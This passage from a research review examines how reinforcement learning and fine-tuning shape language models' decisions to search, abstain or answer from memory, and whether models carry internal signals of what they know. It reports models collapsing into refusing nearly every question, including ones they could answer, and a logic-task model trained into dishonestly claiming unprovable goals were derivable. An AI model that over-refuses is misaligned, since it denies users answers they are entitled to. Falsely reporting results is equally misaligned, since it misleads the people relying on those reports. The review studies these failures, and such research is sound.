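The set of questions a model can answer from memory changes as it trains. In a run by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. *Smart-Searcher* encourages this change by rewarding the use of internal knowledge and by training the model to learn the facts it retrieves, so that it can later answer similar questions without searching.

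Tang and colleagues therefore designed SAAS to update its estimate of the boundary throughout training. For each question, the model makes some attempts with search and some without. If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search reduces the reward. If only attempts with search are correct, only searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt reduce the reward. These deductions apply only to correct answers, and only after a first stage in which the model learns to search freely.

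On questions that a 7B model could answer from memory, Search-R1 searched 82.8% of the time and SAAS 45.9%. SAAS was also more accurate over all questions, at 48.7% compared with 42.9% for Search-R1. In a separate test on a 3B model, fixing the boundary before training reduced SAAS's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.8%. Applying the deductions from the start reduced it to 40.9%. Deducting a fixed amount for every search did worse still, and training collapsed around step 250.

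Reinforcement learning may not be essential to the result. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a filtered set of sampled attempts, with no reward for avoiding searches. It searched on 52.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, a rate much closer to SAAS's than to Search-R1's.

### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

An agent that searches selectively may be responding to how difficult a question looks rather than to whether it can answer from memory. SAAS searched on 29.4% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer from memory, but on 78.0% of such questions from MuSiQue, slightly more than Search-R1 did. MuSiQue's questions combine two to four facts, so they look difficult. A model that searched based only on a question's complexity would produce the same pattern.

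A model with uncertain self-knowledge might also behave this way for good reason. Before training, the 7B model could answer 55.7% of TriviaQA questions directly but only 8.8% of MuSiQue questions. If it has only a vague sense of whether it knows a particular answer, it should also consider how often it is right on questions of that kind. The difference between the datasets shows that the type of question matters a great deal to the decision, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

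Comparisons within a dataset are more informative because the format stays the same. The one model in IKEA that searched selectively averaged 0.56 searches per question on easy questions from PopQA, a set of one-fact questions, and 1.09 on hard ones. However, the easy questions are probably about better-known people and works, and a model can often tell from a name whether someone is famous.

Performance on questions with no known answer gives another reason for caution. Lin and colleagues tested their 3B models on such questions and counted a search as the correct decision. Search-R1 scored 98.5% because it nearly always searched. The model trained with a reward deduction for each search scored 43.3%, so it tried to answer more than half of the questions from memory. That looks more like a general reluctance to search than an ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge.

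Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, instead count searches on unanswerable questions as waste, since no document can supply the answer. A high score on search decisions therefore means different things in the two studies. Under either view, searching on an unanswerable question does not test what a particular model has memorized.

### Deciding when to give up

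Searching doesn't always work, so a search agent also needs to decide when to stop and say that it doesn't have enough information. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7B model to make this decision on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Some runs started from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and others from a version that had already learned to search by imitating 5,000 attempts by a stronger model.

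They first tried three simpler approaches:

- **Imitating refusals.** When 10%, 20% or 30% of the imitation examples were refusals, the model gave up on 11%, 13% and 11% of questions. Adding more examples had almost no effect.
- **Adding unanswerable questions.** With 30% unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning, the model that started without search practice gave up on 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The one with search practice gave up on only 1.8%.
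- **A fixed reward for giving up.** A reward of just 0.05 made the model without search practice give up on 99.9% of questions. The one with practice could handle larger rewards, but got fewer questions right.

The second result shows that training a model to refuse questions nobody can answer doesn't reliably teach it to refuse the ones it can't answer itself. The third is more surprising, because a reward of 0.05 should lead a model to answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. The race described by Bottman and Oblomkov probably explains it. Chen and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, prompted to search, got only about 2% of such questions exactly right. If Zhang and colleagues' model started at a similar level, then until it learned to search, giving up would have earned more than trying.

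Their own method, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for giving up on harder questions. It estimates the model's success rate *p* on each training question in advance, then sets the reward for giving up at 1 − *p*ᵞ. The exponent γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering is the better choice when the model is right more than half the time. At γ = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 25%. Another adjustment lowers the reward for giving up when the model gives up more often than its estimated success rates justify, and raises it when the model gives up too rarely.

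The table shows results for the model with search practice.

| Reward for giving up | Right | Gave up | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions and right answers by only 2.3 percentage points, so the model mostly gave up on questions it would have got wrong. But AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer loses a point, AWA-RL with γ = 1 averages 0.299 per question and the fixed reward of 0.6 averages 0.297. AWA-RL's clearest benefit is preventing total collapse in the model without search practice, which gave up on 24.6% of questions with γ = 0.2 and got 45.9% right.

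Giving up after a search also requires less self-knowledge than deciding whether to search. The agent can check whether the documents contain the answer, and so could anyone else who read them. In the parish example, the agent can see that the results never mention the census and stop there.

Searching can make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They report that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24% and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%, both in relative terms. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Across the other eight, abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. When they allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy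 leveled off after about seven, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling.

### Thinking for longer

Extra reasoning is useful if it makes a right answer more likely, so a model with good self-knowledge would stop early on questions it knows and on questions it can't answer however long it reasons. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) tested the second kind by deleting a necessary number from grade-school math problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones, and it abstained on only 16.5% of the incomplete ones. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged about 200 tokens on both and abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete ones.

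Reasoning models often noticed the missing information early, then returned to the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user meant. The defect therefore affected their behavior, but it made them work longer instead of stopping. This is a plausible result of training on problems that all have solutions, where continuing to try sometimes raises the reward and never lowers it. The pattern isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much on the incomplete problems but abstained on 55.7% of them, more than GPT-4o. It also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since s1.1, a reasoning model trained by imitation, wrote 5,024 tokens on the incomplete problems and abstained on 16.0%.

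More reasoning brought little benefit to o4-mini in the search experiments either. When Xie and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, and the number of tokens used per correct response almost tripled.

For unknown questions, it matters more whether reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that it does in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. The models they tested performed 6.9% worse on average without reasoning than with it. On trivia questions, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% without reasoning and 60.1% when it could reason first.

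They also found that models don't make the best use of this ability by default. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by 0.8 points on average across four reasoning models and two sets of factual questions. On competition mathematics, the same instruction slightly lowered the scores of three models, which suggests they already reasoned as well as they could there. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, improved on mathematics too.

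Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on questions from TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a reply that contained the right answer along with other text, and 0 for a wrong one, with a small deduction for bad formatting. Exact matches rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain came from giving answers in the expected form. Accuracy rose less, from 60.1% to 70.0%, when a second language model extracted the answer from each reply before scoring. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning raised this second measure only to 63.8%.

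By the same measure, accuracy on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, where the facts are more obscure, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Better reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but not one it never learned, such as a census figure.

The training lengthened the reasoning only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it produced the answer earlier in its reasoning. Ma and Hewitt suggest that this may partly reflect better calibration, with the model recognizing that it doesn't need to reason further. It could equally mean that training made the right answer easier to recall. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare how long the model reasons on questions it can answer immediately and on questions where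 longer reasoning makes it more likely to be right.

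## Whether models carry an internal signal of what they know

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on its own ignorance only if the network has an internal signal of that ignorance, or if training can create one. Researchers have looked for such a signal by reading and altering models' activations, and by giving models tasks on which they do better if they notice what they do not know.

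### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to estimate, from a question alone, their chance of answering it correctly, and the models did this well on questions like those in training.

The network therefore has some information about its chances of being right before it writes an answer, though that information may come only from how difficult the question looks.

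### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more specific signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to recognizable ideas. The researchers asked two small versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

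The team then searched for features that were active on one group of names and not on the other, across all four categories. One feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the made-up film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

These features affect whether the model refuses. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused almost every question in their sample and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Editing the network so that it could no longer produce this feature sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma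 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. To retrieve a fact, the model uses attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some carry facts from the name to where the answer will appear. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less to known names too.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, traced a similar switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the name is unfamiliar, the default features stay active and the model declines.

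If a feature for unknown names controls refusal, training could change how often a model abstains without changing its internal signal of what it knows. An abstention reward could strengthen the link between the feature and refusal, and a correctness-only reward could weaken it. The feature also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Ferrando and colleagues found it with a dictionary built from the pre-trained model, yet it controlled refusals in the chat model. They suggest that fine-tuning used a mechanism that pre-training had already produced.

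However, a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or place. It may have seen a parish's name hundreds of times without ever seeing the parish's population in 1865. The Anthropic study traced a hallucination to this gap. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognized his name, which suppressed the refusal, and it named a paper he hadn't written.

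Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied more closely to the answer. They took questions that a chat model had answered and examined its activations just before each answer. One feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to missing information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

The model made little use of the familiarity signal when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and altering the features changed this only a little.

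### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may also detect that something is wrong with a question and still fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM, the set of edited competition problems, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained correctly on 18–52% of the problems. On the rest, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

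The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the models could abstain correctly on 19–47% of the problems where the full attempt had ended in an invented answer, and on 53–85% of those where it had run out of tokens. These figures may overstate how well the models understood the problem, because each interruption gave them another chance to say "I don't know". They gave that reply at only 6–37% of all interruptions in failed attempts, compared with 70–87% in attempts that ended in a correct abstention.

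When the researchers asked for explanations, 81–99% were correct, but the prompt asked why the question was unanswerable and so revealed that it was.

Probes provide a better comparison because the team fitted them to activations from both answerable and unanswerable problems. Their accuracy rose during the reasoning and ended above 80% for most models. The team also developed a method that monitors the reasoning and intervenes to encourage abstention. In three of the models, it raised correct abstention on SUM from 17–37% to 61–74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by one to two and a half percentage points. But correct abstention here meant declining to answer unanswerable problems, so the experiment didn't test self-knowledge.

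Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe to test what information remained in a model's activations after training had made it dishonest. In the runs of their logic task that collapsed, the model had learned to almost always claim that the goal was derivable. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted the probe to the activations at the end of the prompt. It separated derivable goals from underivable ones with 99% accuracy.

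They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but training had shifted the scores, so with the original cutoff the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable goals as derivable. In models that stayed honest or became honest again, the original cutoff still gave at least 91% accuracy.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represented the truth, although their answers no longer reflected it. But before training, the model gave the right verdict on about 99% of underivable goals, so the probe may instead have learned to detect the verdict the model was about to give. Training could then have pushed every verdict towards "derivable", but less strongly for underivable goals. Under either explanation, the activations still distinguished the two kinds of goal when the answers no longer did.

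The probe detects whether a goal can be derived, which is a property of the logic problem rather than of the model's competence. To earn the reward for answering "underivable", the model also had to list everything that could be derived, and before training about 23% of its lists were invalid. The probe was right about nearly all the goals, including ones for which the model couldn't produce a valid list, so the model couldn't have used the probe's output to predict which attempts would fail.

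### What a probe can prove

A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers fit the probe to labels the model doesn't have, which finds the combination of activations that best matches those labels, even if that combination has no effect on the answer. GradientDissenter's token counts may be an example, since they are probably available inside the network but the models couldn't report them.

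To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this, using random features for comparison. Their strongest evidence comes from removing the unknown-name feature, because that shows what the feature contributes in normal operation. The evidence from strengthening features is weaker, because they added a pattern about twice as large as the model's usual activations at that layer, which may have put the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

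A probe may also learn to detect fame instead of knowledge if the questions the model can answer are mostly about famous people and the ones it can't are mostly about obscure people. One way to check is to give the same questions to two models that know different facts. The probe's scores should be similar for both models if it detects fame, but should depend on what each model can answer if it detects the model's knowledge.

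Probe results also depend on where in the text researchers apply the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that probe readings matched the models' stated reasons best after the models had written out their reasoning, with no comparable match beforehand. This suggests that the models worked out their reasons as they wrote. The probes on SUM may likewise be picking up what a model has already written by the end of its reasoning, such as that a condition is missing. Such a signal can still help a model abstain, but it doesn't meet Lindsey's condition that introspection must not pass through text the model has already written.

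Probes can also mislead researchers about the effects of training. If researchers fit a new probe after training, its success shows only that the information is still somewhere in the activations. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Nabi (2026) in which GRPO left the accuracy of refitted probes intact but changed the direction they read. A probe fitted before training and kept fixed is a stricter test of whether the original signal survived. A failed probe doesn't prove that the signal is absent, because a simple classifier at one position can miss information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

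### The Delegate Game

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an internal signal by giving it choices that depend on one. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted a method from animal research in which an animal can skip a trial when it is uncertain. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate.

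The model first takes a baseline test, which shows the experimenter which questions it gets right. Before the game, it sees the teammate's graded answers to 50 other questions, so it can judge how good the teammate is. It never has to describe its confidence, so it can't succeed just by imitating how people express doubt. Delegating, like searching in the earlier examples, makes self-knowledge useful even though only right answers count.

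*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, measured the correlation between a model's decisions to delegate and its errors on the baseline test. A correlation of 1 would mean the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. The highest correlation for any model was 0.32. At that level, a model that gets half the questions right and delegates half of them would make the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

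Some of that correlation could come from visible signs that a question is difficult. Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for the type of answer or human difficulty rating where available. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked each model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for its estimate. With these controls, the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Many models showed a statistically significant effect, and newer models generally did better, but few showed the effect on all four sets.

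A model can be confident and wrong, so errors on the baseline test are an imperfect measure of its uncertainty. Where probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options. Entropy's correlation with delegating reached nearly 0.5, again after controlling for surface cues. The models' decisions to delegate were therefore more closely related to their uncertainty than to their errors.

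The surface cues were often at least as influential, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation pointed in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at answering them.

The team benefits from a model's self-knowledge only if it scores higher than it would if the model always answered or always delegated. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions in GPQA and 8.6 on the factual questions in SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored substantially lower than it would have under the better of those two policies. This was partly because some models rarely delegated, even when the teammate had answered every question in the record correctly.

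Ackerman also tested whether the result depended on the format. In the main game, potential answers compete with the option to delegate, and this competition might affect the decision without any self-assessment. When models had to decide whether to delegate before answering, the effect shrank but generally remained.

In another version, models had no teammate and could either pass or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. This scoring resembles an abstention reward with a penalty of 1. The models' choices in this version depended more on how hard they thought the question was for people in general, so training with an abstention reward might also teach models to respond to how hard a question seems.

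The controls can't rule out every alternative explanation. Developers may have trained some models to recognize the types of questions the models usually get wrong, which would be a form of memorization.

### Introspection and the role of reinforcement learning

Experiments on introspection test whether models have access to their own states. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own behavior better than a second model did, even though the second had been fine-tuned on the first model's behavior. This suggests the first model had information the second lacked. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

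However, a model can sometimes predict its own behavior without looking inward. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that wasn't in the training data. According to the paper, the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word and reused that association when asked about itself.

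Predicting one's own answer is also different from knowing whether it is right. Ackerman tested whether models could predict their answers by telling them that an earlier answer was wrong, without showing it to them, and asking for a different one. Three OpenAI models avoided repeating their answers on both sets of questions in a way that no alternative explanation could account for. The pattern of success across models differed from that in the Delegate Game, which suggests that the two abilities are separate.

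Lindsey provides more direct evidence that a model can consult its earlier activations. When Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its judgment therefore depended on those activations, not just on the text. The experiment doesn't show that the model can check whether it has stored a fact.

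These experiments show little about what outcome rewards contribute. Lindsey found that models that had only been pre-trained couldn't reliably detect injected concepts, so later training matters, but couldn't tell which part of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the ability in OLMo to training on pairs of better and worse answers, and found that the comparison between them was essential. After training on pairs, the rate of correct detections was 14 percentage points higher than the rate of false alarms. After fine-tuning on only the better answers, it was 14 points lower.

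Training on pairs from any single subject area in the data produced some ability to detect injected concepts. GRPO also contrasts better answers with worse ones, so it might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test outcome rewards.

The study also found a mechanism in Gemma 3 that resembles the refusal switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the experimenter asks about an injected thought, some features produce "No" by default. Unusual activity elsewhere in the network suppresses these features, which allows the model to say "Yes". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name turns off the default refusal.

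Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested more directly whether outcome training improves an internal signal. They evaluated 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on grade-school math as it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but probes for three types of reasoning mistake performed about the same across checkpoints, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84. A separate probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (AUROC 0.93) but was close to chance on the reasoning steps.

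In this run, outcome training changed how the model produced its final answer without making mistakes easier to detect in its activations. This is compatible with the improvement that Zeng and colleagues found in a larger model's stated confidence, since a model could learn to use an unchanged signal better. But Bangera and Gupta's model was small, and its accuracy rose by only about three points. Rewarding only correctness may also have done little to strengthen the signal. Repeating the measurements during training with an abstention reward would show whether the signal improves when the model is rewarded for recognizing likely mistakes.

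## Memorising which questions are known, or learning to check

Training can make a model say "I don't know" to mostly the right questions without giving it any way to assess itself. At least three mechanisms could produce this behavior. A memorized knowledge state is a stored record of whether the model knows the answer to one particular question. A surface rule responds to something visible in the question, such as a rare name, an old date or a long problem statement. A self-check responds to the model's own state, such as whether it can recall a fact or whether a calculation keeps giving different results.

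All three can earn the same reward on the training questions, but they lead to different behavior when the question or the model changes.

| | New question | Same question, reworded | Answer learned since training | Answer lost since training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized knowledge state | Abstains no more on unknown questions than on known ones | The stored state may no longer apply | Still abstains | Still answers |
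| Surface rule | Abstains if the question looks hard, even if the model could answer it | Changes only if the cue changes | Still abstains | Still answers |
| Self-check | Abstains mostly on questions it can't answer | Changes only if the rewording affects whether it can answer | Starts answering | Starts abstaining |

A surface rule and a self-check usually give the same answer for a question about an obscure parish, because the model can't answer most questions that look hard. Good choices on new questions are evidence against memorization, but they don't show whether the model has learned a surface rule or a self-check. The last two columns distinguish between these because the question stays the same while the model's knowledge changes.

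Real models may combine these mechanisms, for example by following a rule about obscure topics and memorising the exceptions. The unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found is a limited kind of self-check, since it indicates only whether a name is familiar.

### How much a model would have to memorize

Information theory gives the smallest amount of storage that memorizing could take, which allows a rough test of the efficiency claim in *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and less if one value is more common. If a share *u* of the questions are unknown, each label carries on average

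*H*(*u*) = −*u* log₂ *u* − (1 − *u*) log₂(1 − *u*) bits.

For *u* = 0.3 this is 0.88 bits, so labeling 15,000 questions takes about 13,200 bits. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters has more than 100,000 parameters for each of those bits. Even if the network stored labels a thousand times less efficiently than the theoretical minimum, it would have over 100 parameters per bit, so capacity doesn't rule out memorizing.

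Combining a surface rule with memorized exceptions takes even fewer bits. If a rule about obscure topics gets 90% of the labels right, storing the exceptions takes at most *H*(0.1), or 0.47 bits per question, about 7,000 bits in total.

The efficiency argument also depends on the size of the self-check, which is fixed, while the store grows by 0.88 bits per question. If specifying the check took 100,000 bits, memorizing would be more compact for any training set of fewer than about 113,000 questions. Nobody has measured the check's size, but it could be small. If pre-training has already built a signal for unfamiliar names, later training only has to strengthen the link between that signal and "I don't know", and the efficiency argument holds even for modest training sets.

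The most compact change is a general shift that makes the model more or less willing to abstain on every question. It takes roughly one number to describe and requires no self-knowledge. Compactness alone therefore doesn't favor a self-check, which also has to earn more reward than the simpler alternatives.

### Why memorized states would earn little

The stronger argument against memorizing is that these training runs made at most one pass through their questions. Bottman and Oblomkov ran their abstention experiment for 100 steps with 64 problems per step, for a total of 6,400 from a set of 7,473 grade-school math problems. In *KARL*, the abstention method that separates exploration from calibration, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made one pass through 19,200 questions.

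When a model trains on each question only once, memorizing whether it knows the answer to a particular question never raises its reward, because it stores this after trying the question and doesn't see the question again. An update can raise later rewards only by changing how the model behaves on other questions. If training went through the questions ten times, what the model memorized on the first pass could raise its rewards on the other nine, so memorizing becomes more plausible as repetitions increase.

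Memorised labels also go out of date. In the search experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions the model could answer from memory rose by 11.6 percentage points in 200 steps, enough to make at least 1,740 of 15,000 memorised labels wrong. A self-check would adjust because it depends on the model's current state.

These arguments count against the model having memorised which questions it knows, but they don't show that it learned to check, because surface rules and general shifts also carry over to new questions. The spillover that Bottman and Oblomkov measured in their logic and code tasks is what a general shift would produce.

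### Abstention problem by problem

Bottman and Oblomkov compared whether a model abstained on individual problems with how well it had done on them earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 500 held-out math problems. They then trained the model with a wrong-answer penalty 25% above the predicted threshold of 2.34. Afterward, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

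The 500 problems were not in the training set, so the difference can't come from the model memorizing which ones it could solve. A general shift in how often the model abstains can't easily explain it either, because the model would already have had to abstain selectively before training. So the model tended to abstain more often on problems it was more likely to fail, whether it learned this in training or did so already.

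The tracking was weak, however. At this penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model is right about 75% of the time. Under Chow's rule, a model with the success rates measured before training would decline every problem in the first group, yet the trained model still answered 89% of them. Some of those answers may have been justified, because the model improved during training. The grouping is also noisy, because a problem with a true success rate of 80% has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the first group. But Bottman and Oblomkov found that at lower penalties, too, the model answered most of the problems that its original success rate gave it reason to decline.

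In both runs at four times the threshold penalty, the general shift toward abstaining overwhelmed any differences between problems, and the model abstained even on those it had solved eight times out of eight. A problem with a 95% success rate would have earned about 0.48 points on average, so a model that could check itself effectively would have kept answering it. The number of training problems the model answered fell to zero between steps 40 and 80 in one run and between steps 40 and 50 in the other. By then its accuracy when answering had reached 80% and 77%, below the 90% that answering requires at this penalty.

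Even so, total abstention doesn't prove that the tracking had disappeared. Suppose a model abstains on 11% of the harder problems and 1% of the easier ones, as at the lower penalty. If training multiplied the odds of abstaining by 20,000 for both groups, the model would abstain on more than 99.9% of the harder problems and 99.5% of the easier ones. The odds would still differ by a factor of 12, but a test with 500 problems could hardly detect the difference. Whether a model appears to know its limits can therefore depend as much on its general tendency to answer as on the quality of its signal.

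The 11% figure comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether the model used a surface rule or a self-check. Math problems with more steps are usually longer and harder, so a model that declined long problems would produce a similar pattern. The model was also able to write out its working before deciding whether to answer, which gave it a chance to notice that it was failing.

### Problems that look hard

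The same ambiguity affects Reinforced Hesitation, in which Mohamadi and colleagues trained models that abstained mostly on hard logic puzzles. The hard puzzles were recognizable from their wording, so a rule such as "decline puzzles with complicated statements" would produce much of the gap in abstention rates between easy and hard puzzles.

Declining every hard puzzle probably wouldn't account for the whole drop in wrong answers. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy, and a model trained without a penalty got 10–20% of puzzles wrong. If it got at least 10% of the easy ones wrong, declining every hard puzzle would still leave wrong answers on 6 or 7% of the whole set. The models trained with penalties got only about 3% wrong or less. In that case, they must have either become better at solving easy puzzles or recognised some of the easy puzzles they were about to get wrong and declined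 them.

Mohamadi and colleagues also asked the same model again whenever it abstained, a method they call self-cascading. With a single attempt, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% of puzzles right and abstained on 19.5%. With up to 64 attempts, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. The extra attempts reduced abstentions by 19 percentage points, while right answers rose by about 15 points and wrong answers by about 4.

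The model had therefore not classified those puzzles as permanently beyond it. It might have been checking its working, abandoning attempts that were going badly and answering when a later one went well. But it would also have answered sometimes if it abstained with a probability based only on how hard the puzzle looked. If it abstained at random on 90% of its attempts at a hard-looking puzzle, it would almost certainly answer at least once in 64 attempts.

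Wei and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in TruthRL as the model recognising the limits of its knowledge. They selected CRAG questions that almost none of the training methods they compared could answer correctly. With retrieved documents, TruthRL's Llama model abstained on 84.5% of these questions, compared with 24% of the full test set, and got the rest wrong. Other methods gave wrong answers to most of these questions.

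This shows that the model abstains where abstaining is most useful. But the way the researchers chose the questions makes it hard to tell why. A question that almost no version of a model can answer is probably about something obscure or complicated, and may well look that way. Questions that one model can answer and a similar model can't would test self-knowledge more directly.

### Supervised refusal training

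Before outcome rewards for abstention became common, researchers taught refusal by imitation. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a widely used method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes its two usual stages. Researchers first find the questions that the model can't answer correctly, then fine-tune it on a dataset that pairs those questions with replies such as "I don't know". Gao and colleagues describe a version that labels each question by sampling several answers and checking their consistency.

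Unlike a reward, such a label applies before the model makes any attempt in training, and it specifies the exact reply. *R-Tuning* nevertheless describes the learned refusal as a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task and improves when the model trains on several tasks. Gao and colleagues argue instead that supervised methods rely on "memorizing specific refusal patterns" rather than learning a decision boundary that adapts to the model, and that this makes models refuse too much.

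Gao and colleagues' own results count against reading the claim to mean that the model memorizes which training questions to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on part of Natural Questions and tested it on the dataset's separate validation questions. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows accuracy on the questions each model answered.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
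|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 40% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57% |
| Correctness-only reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

On new questions that the model answered, accuracy was 57% after R-Tuning, compared with 40% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the model had only learned to refuse particular training questions, its abstentions on new questions would have been unrelated to whether it could answer them, and accuracy would have stayed near 40%. It therefore learned something that carried over to new questions, whether a surface rule or a self-check. Training also lasted only one pass, which gave the model little opportunity to memorize individual labels.

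Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning shows a smaller effect. On CRAG without retrieved documents, their Llama model was right on 28.9% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and on about 40% of the questions it answered after R-Tuning. But before any fine-tuning, the model was right on 47% of the questions it answered. Fine-tuning on the reference answers apparently reduced accuracy by more than the selective refusals recovered.

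Gao and colleagues' claim could also mean that the model learns a stock reply and uses it too readily. This fits their results, in which R-Tuning reduced the share of right answers from 40.0% to 24.8% and led to heavy refusal on some other datasets. However, a surface rule or a general shift towards refusing could also cause excess refusals, so they aren't evidence of memorising in particular.

The model trained with the three-valued reward did better than R-Tuning at a similar abstention rate, but not necessarily because it had better self-knowledge. Reinforcement learning also improves the answers. With a correctness-only reward, the model got 56.3% of all questions right, compared with 40.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the model trained with the three-valued reward could answer as well as the correctness-only one, selective abstention raised its accuracy by 19 points, close to R-Tuning's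 17. If it couldn't, its abstentions were more selective than R-Tuning's. Requiring it to answer every question would show whether it could.

### Fixed labels and fresh ones

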